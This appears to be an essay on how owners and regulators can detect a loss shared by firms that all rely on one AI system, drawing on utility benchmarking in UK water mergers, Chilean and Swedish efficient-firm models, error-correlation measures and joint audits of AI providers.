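The owner loses 12 in every row. A comparator run by people shows only the AI's net advantage, while a comparator run by an equally capable system shows only the difference between the two systems' losses, which can be zero even if the systems fail in unrelated ways.

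An owner can learn more by comparing particular activities than overall profits. If one firm's system overpays suppliers by 12 and the other's wastes 12 on advertising, the firms' profits match but their purchasing costs don't. SES, a water company that Pennon bought, was expensive but still a useful comparator on leakage. It lost 76.2 litres per property a day to leaks in 2022–23, compared with 103 at Pennon's South West Water, according to *Our response to CMA’s consultation*, a submission by CCW, the consumer body for water.

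A firm that doesn't use the AI system earns 80 when it could earn 88, and without compensation its owners would probably buy the system too. Suppose it has ten AI-run rivals, and comparing purchasing costs with it helps each rival recover 3 of the 12 it loses. Together the rivals gain 30 a year, but no single owner would spend 8 to recover 3. A levy of 0.8 on each rival would cover the compensation. The case for sharing the cost is similar in water, where Ofwat argued that losing SES as a comparator could harm all water customers in England and Wales, not just those of the merged company.

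One rough valuation of a comparator comes from Pennon's purchase of Bournemouth Water in 2015. The CMA's estimates of the main kinds of harm to comparison, listed in Ofwat (2016), add up to between £16 million and £36 million, mostly from weaker service targets. The CMA did not consider this enough to prejudice Ofwat's work, and it acknowledged that its methods had limitations.

A comparator may also have to stay in place for years before its results are informative. If each firm's own luck typically moves its result by 10 points a year, a gap of 8 points between the comparator and the average of ten other firms would take about seven years of results to reach twice its likely error.

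Over that time, the people running the comparator could lose their skills. They would have fewer colleagues in the trade to learn from, and ambitious staff might leave for firms with better tools. If the comparator's result slipped from 80 to 70, the AI-run firms' lead would grow from 8 to 18 even though they had not improved. To notice the decline, a regulator would have to check the comparator against its own past costs. It would also have to check that the staff were not simply following advice from the same AI system the other firms use.

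A large firm could instead have people run one division without the AI system. If the division makes up a tenth of the business, this costs about 0.8 a year, and the owner benefits directly from whatever the firm learns from it. But the division is a poor comparator if head office still uses the AI system to choose the division's suppliers or set its budget.

### Using changes over time

Firms seldom adopt a system on the same day, so researchers can compare early adopters with firms that have not adopted yet. The study of German petrol stations used this method to measure how pricing software affected margins, which was what drivers needed to know. The method is less useful to an owner. A firm that adopts the AI system goes from earning 80 to earning 88, so a study would measure a gain of 8. It would not detect the loss of 12, because no firm in the study ever earned 100.

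Staggering updates to a system can also restore a comparison between firms. Suppose the provider releases a version that reduces the loss from 12 to 5. If every firm receives it in the same week, all their results rise to 95 and their boards see a good year. If a randomly chosen half of the firms receive it six months earlier, those firms move ahead of the others at a yearly rate of 7. Each waiting firm loses about 3.5 from the delay. Staggering would also expose a harmful update before it reached every firm, but it would not reveal a failing that both versions share.

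A firm with many branches can run an experiment by withdrawing the AI system from some of them at random. What it learns depends on which decisions it takes away from the system. Suppose the whole loss comes from the choice of suppliers, and people would choose them as well as possible.

| Decisions that people take over | Branch result | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88 | 0 |
| All | 80 | −8 |
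| Choice of suppliers only | 100 | +12 |

Withdrawing the system from every decision makes it look good, while withdrawing it from one kind of decision exposes the loss. The firm therefore needs some idea of which decisions to test, or enough branches to test several separately. If luck typically shifts a branch's yearly result by 10 points, a one-year test needs about 6 branches in each group for a difference of 12 points to be twice its likely error, and about 13 for a difference of 8. The method works badly if branches affect one another, for example because a supplier gives every branch a discount based on the firm's total orders.

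Where withdrawing a system would be dangerous, a second one can run silently alongside it. Researchers compared the two versions of the sepsis model this way. This works for predictions because researchers can check both scores against whether the patient develops sepsis. It works less well for decisions, because if the silent system would have charged a different price, nobody can observe how customers would have responded.

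Outages look like natural experiments, since the provider's system goes down regardless of how any one firm is doing. Their main drawback is that they are short. An advantage of 8 a year from the AI system is only about 0.02 a day, while a firm's own luck typically moves a day's result by about 0.5. Even if luck were unrelated across firms, distinguishing a one-day effect from chance would take around 2,300 firms. Staff also have to take over without warning, so an outage shows how well a firm handles an emergency rather than how well people would run it.

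A suspension lasting months would give better evidence about profits, provided that some firms used other systems and kept running as before. Short outages could still be useful for studying prices, which researchers can observe by the minute. But a petrol station that loses its pricing software might leave its last price on the sign. Its margin would then hardly change, and the software would wrongly appear to have no effect.

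### Replacing peers with an outside measure

A principal can avoid the problem of similar peers by measuring performance without them. The simplest way is to test an AI system on past cases with known outcomes, such as purchases for which the firm still has all the competing offers. If the system regularly picks an offer that costs 3% more than an equally good one, the test shows the loss even if every firm in the industry makes the same mistake.

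Many decisions leave no such record. A bank knows which of its borrowers repaid, but not whether the applicants it rejected would have. To find out, it would have to lend to a few of those applicants at random and accept some bad debts. The definition of a good outcome can also be wrong, as it was in Epic's own tests of its sepsis model.

More ambitiously, regulators have tried to calculate what the costs of a whole efficient firm would be. Chile built its regulation of monopolies around such an "efficient firm", which *Regulación por empresa eficiente* defines as one that meets demand at the lowest technically possible cost. Spain has used a comparable model for electricity networks. In principle, this yardstick would expose a shared loss in full, because the calculated firm does not overpay its suppliers even when every real firm does.

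But companies can dispute every assumption in the calculation. After almost 20 years of using the method, Chilean regulators and companies were still arguing bitterly over how to treat depreciation in telephone and water charges. When the two sides disagree over water charges, each proposes figures and an arbitrator must choose between them, a procedure called final-offer arbitration. This should encourage moderate proposals, since an arbitrator is likely to reject an extreme one, but the offers have been far apart. The common explanation is that each side makes separate offers for many parts of the company's costs. *A model of arbitration in regulation* finds that reducing the number of offers would make little difference unless each side could make only one. *Conflict Resolution in the Electricity Sector*, by Fischer, Palma-Behnke and Guevara-Cedeño, describes the panel of experts that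 resolves electricity disputes in Chile.

New technology is particularly difficult to handle. In *Problemas de Implementación de la Empresa Eficiente*, Fuentes and Saavedra (2007) proposed adding newly available technology to Chile's model firm, provided an assessment found that including it would benefit society. This would give real companies the right incentive to keep up. With AI, the regulator would have to estimate what a firm run by the new system could achieve. If it took that estimate from firms already using the system, it would put 88 into the model instead of 100, and the standard would include the loss those firms share.

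### How Sweden's model ended

Sweden tried this approach. *Laws and regulations of Swedish power distribution systems 1996-2012* (Wallnerström and Bertling, 2010) reports that the regulator struggled to restrain the charges of the country's roughly 180 local electricity networks after the market opened in 1996. In 2003 the regulator began using a computer model that designed an imaginary network for each company, based on conditions the company couldn't influence.

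The model calculated the cost of a simple network with one route to each customer. It added the cost of as much spare capacity as customers would be willing to pay for, and standard allowances for administration and lost energy. It then deducted an amount if the real network was less reliable than expected. The regulator divided the company's revenue by the result. It accepted ratios up to 1.3 in the first year, then gradually lowered the limit.

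That margin shows how imprecise the measure was. If the model valued a network at 100, a company could charge 130 without attracting attention. A shared loss that added 12 to every company's costs could have gone unnoticed in the first year, even though the yardstick did not depend on the other companies' results.

The regulator demanded repayments from several companies each year, and the companies went to court. Critics argued that the model ignored history, because its imaginary network would leave out lines that a company had built to an area where demand later fell. They also argued that the model was not robust enough to be objective, a question that Wallnerström and Bertling had studied. The cases about 2003 alone would have lasted years, and each later year would have added more. In late 2008 the two sides settled all the disputes up to 2007. Fewer companies had to repay, and the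 sums were much smaller than the regulator had asked for. The regulator abandoned the model in January 2009.

The change did not result from a finding that the companies had been efficient. Wallnerström and Bertling conclude that a regulator needs a constructive dialogue with companies and has to balance detail against manageability. The planned replacement, due in 2012, started from the companies' own recent costs. It was easier to defend, but it would have passed on any excess cost the companies shared. According to *Reference Models and Incentive Regulation of Electricity Distribution Networks*, most regulators had preferred to benchmark real companies from the beginning.

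Some companies have no domestic peers. Network Rail runs most of Britain's railway infrastructure, so its regulator has to look abroad for comparators. Foreign railways differ in traffic, wages, terrain and accounting rules, and a 20% gap in the cost of maintaining a mile of track might come from any of these. Foreign railways might also plan their maintenance with the same AI system, in which case the comparison still wouldn't be independent.

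### Why separate accounts do not create separate decisions

When companies merge, a regulator can ask the new owner to keep reporting their results separately. Pennon agreed to do this for SES in the CMA's *Phase 1 Undertakings in Lieu of a Reference* of June 2024. It must give Ofwat separate past and forecast costs and performance figures for the South West, Bristol and SES regions. An independent auditor must confirm that Pennon has divided costs between its companies correctly, and Pennon's board must confirm at every price review that it has kept its promises. SES was still publishing its own figures after the merger, in its *Annual Performance Report and Regulatory Reporting 2025*.

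This remedy costs little because SES already produced the information. The CMA reasoned that the harm would come from treating SES and the rest of Pennon's water business as one comparator, so separate figures would prevent it. But the undertakings don't require SES to have separate managers or suppliers. The CMA also rejected a proposed clause against any action that could reduce Ofwat's ability to compare companies' efficiency. It considered the clause unnecessary because Pennon already had to supply whatever information Ofwat needed.

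Ofwat recognised the limits of separate figures in 2016, when Severn Trent bought a small company, Dee Valley, and planned to keep separate English and Welsh licences. It wrote that companies with the same owner tend to have similar management practices and so behave alike. It therefore assessed the merger as the complete loss of an independent comparator, but concluded that the loss was tolerable. Ofgem (2023), the energy regulator for Great Britain, also treats a loss of variety in management as a separate harm from a loss of information about costs and performance.

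Suppose 17 companies have independent errors, and then two of them start taking all their decisions together and making identical errors. A simple average of the 17 includes the pair's shared error twice, so the effective number of independent comparators falls to 15.2. If the regulator counted the pair as one company, the number would be 16.

Separate figures are still useful because they show how hills or old pipes affect costs in each region and let a regulator see if one region falls behind the other. In the first years after a merger, they may also reflect decisions that the old managers took independently. But customers have good reason to want the companies to become more alike. CCW, which supported separate reporting, pointed out that Bristol Water had 24 complaints per 10,000 connections while SES had 41, and suggested that SES could learn from Bristol Water. If SES does, its customers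 benefit, but Ofwat has one less difference to use when it compares the companies.

Targets can converge as well. When the CMA accepted similar promises about Bristol Water in 2022, Pennon said that performance commitments would be consistent across its water businesses unless there were material reasons for them to differ. Promises may also expire, as the CMA found for two older water mergers, though Pennon's current ones have no fixed end date.

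A report on who or what takes each decision would be more useful than further separate accounts, which firms that share an AI system already have. The original law on water mergers, the Water Act 1989, was closer to this idea because, as the CMA describes it, it was concerned with the number of companies "under independent control". Two separately owned lenders may not meet that standard in mortgage lending if neither ever overrules the model they share.

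### Choosing systems that fail differently

A regulator could limit the share of an industry that depends on one provider. Suppose ten firms use the same provider's system, and the regulator makes five of them switch to another provider's. With the error correlations that Begin and colleagues found in small open models, the ten firms would count as 1.7 independent comparators after the switch, up from 1.4. If errors were unrelated across providers, they would count as 2.7, so limiting reliance on any one provider achieves only part of the possible gain.

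It would be better to compare how the systems behave. Suppose two systems assess the same 1,000 past loans, and each gets 100 of them wrong. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 10 loans and at least one would be wrong on about 190, so they would share about 5% of the loans that either got wrong. If both are instead wrong on 40, at least one is wrong on 160, and the shared portion is 25%. On a scale where 0 is the overlap expected by chance and 1 is complete overlap, 25% becomes 0.21. Tieman and Markou use a refined version of this measure.

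This test needs loans with known outcomes, and a principal who has those can already audit each system directly. Tieman and Markou propose comparing writing samples, which requires neither the right answers nor access to a model's internals, so a regulator could use the comparison to decide which systems to test further. The link between its results and shared errors was strongest on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. But the link was distinguishable from zero on only four of the ten benchmarks taken individually, which is too weak a basis for telling a particular bank that its system is independent.

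Tieman and Markou suggest that comparisons of AI agents should cover the complete configuration, including instructions, memory and tools. An audit would have to cover all of these too and be repeated after major changes, since two firms could start with different models and later adopt the same tools. It would also need to check for a common bias, because systems can share one even when their rate of shared errors is low.

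### Examining the provider

If hundreds of firms use one AI system, it seems wasteful for each of them to look for the same fault. Suppose a thorough inspection costs 30 and has an even chance of finding and removing the shared loss of 12. Counting only the first year, the expected gain to each client is 6, so no client would pay for the inspection alone. If ten clients split the cost, each would pay 3 for the same expected gain.

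The clients may still not fund the inspection, because each gets the correction free if the other nine go ahead, and those nine can still profit by paying 3.33 each. If every client reasons this way, nobody inspects. This free-rider problem is worse if competition passes the savings on to customers, because the clients then pay for the inspection while their customers get most of the benefit. A client could keep the gain for itself by finding the fault secretly and working around it, but the loss would then continue everywhere else.

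A joint audit avoids both duplication and free-riding if every client has to contribute. The money is easiest to collect through the provider's fee, but an auditor who depends on the provider for work has a reason to be lenient. Pennon's undertakings partly address this problem, because if the CMA or Ofwat has serious concerns about compliance, the CMA can make Pennon pay for an external auditor who is approved by the CMA and reports to both authorities. A similar rule for AI providers would have to set a timetable for audits, since a shared loss makes every client look normal and an authority that waited for serious concerns might never start.

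A single audit also creates a new dependence, because if the auditor misses a fault, every client misses it too. If each auditor has a 50% chance of missing a fault, two working independently would both miss it 25% of the time. But if both rely on the same AI system to examine the evidence, the figure could stay close to 50%. The risk is greater if that system comes from the provider under inspection, because models that Kim and colleagues used as judges overstated the accuracy of other models from the same company.

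Auditors of the AI provider can examine the model, its training and records from many clients, which individual clients usually can't do. They are less likely to find losses caused by one client's instructions or data. They also need an outside measure of good performance, because a system that costs every client 12 would pass a check that only tests whether it treats all clients alike.

### What firms give up by being different

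These remedies must be weighed against the benefits of using the best available system. Firms often share a system because it is good, and in the example even a flawed one earns each firm 8 more than people could. A rule that moved five of the ten firms to a system earning 84 would cost those five a total of 20 a year, and their customers might pay part of that through higher prices.

Whether the cost is worthwhile depends heavily on the number of firms. Suppose keeping one firm under human management costs 8 a year for seven years, or 56 in total, and has a 20% chance of revealing the shared loss. If it does, each of the other firms recovers 12 a year for five years.

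| Other firms in the industry | Shared loss | Expected gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 12 | 228 | 56 |
| 2 | 12 | 24 | 56 |
| 19 | 1 | 19 | 56 |

With three firms, it would be better to test the system on known cases. The last row is harder to act on, because nobody knows the size of the shared loss before finding it. A human-run comparator also becomes more expensive as AI improves. If AI-run firms earned 110 a year, a human-run firm still earning 80 would cost its owners 30 a year. Human comparators are therefore cheapest to keep while AI offers little advantage, when a shared system is also likely to have the fewest users.

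British regulators already weigh comparison against efficiency when utilities merge. Oxera's *Water mergers* reports that Ofwat revised its method in April 2025 and agreed to consider whether proven benefits to customers would reduce the harm to comparison. A similar regime has applied to energy networks since 2023. Oxera advises merging companies and had argued for the change. A regulator could assess a shared AI system in the same way, but the harm would be harder to measure than the benefit. A firm can show what it saved in its first year with the system, but its accounts don't record the losses that comparison no longer reveals.

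In medicine, the main concern is harm to patients rather than expense. A hospital could not reasonably give some patients a worse sepsis warning just to preserve a comparator. It could instead run a second model without showing clinicians its output, which would leave care unchanged and add little expense beyond computing and staff time to review the records.
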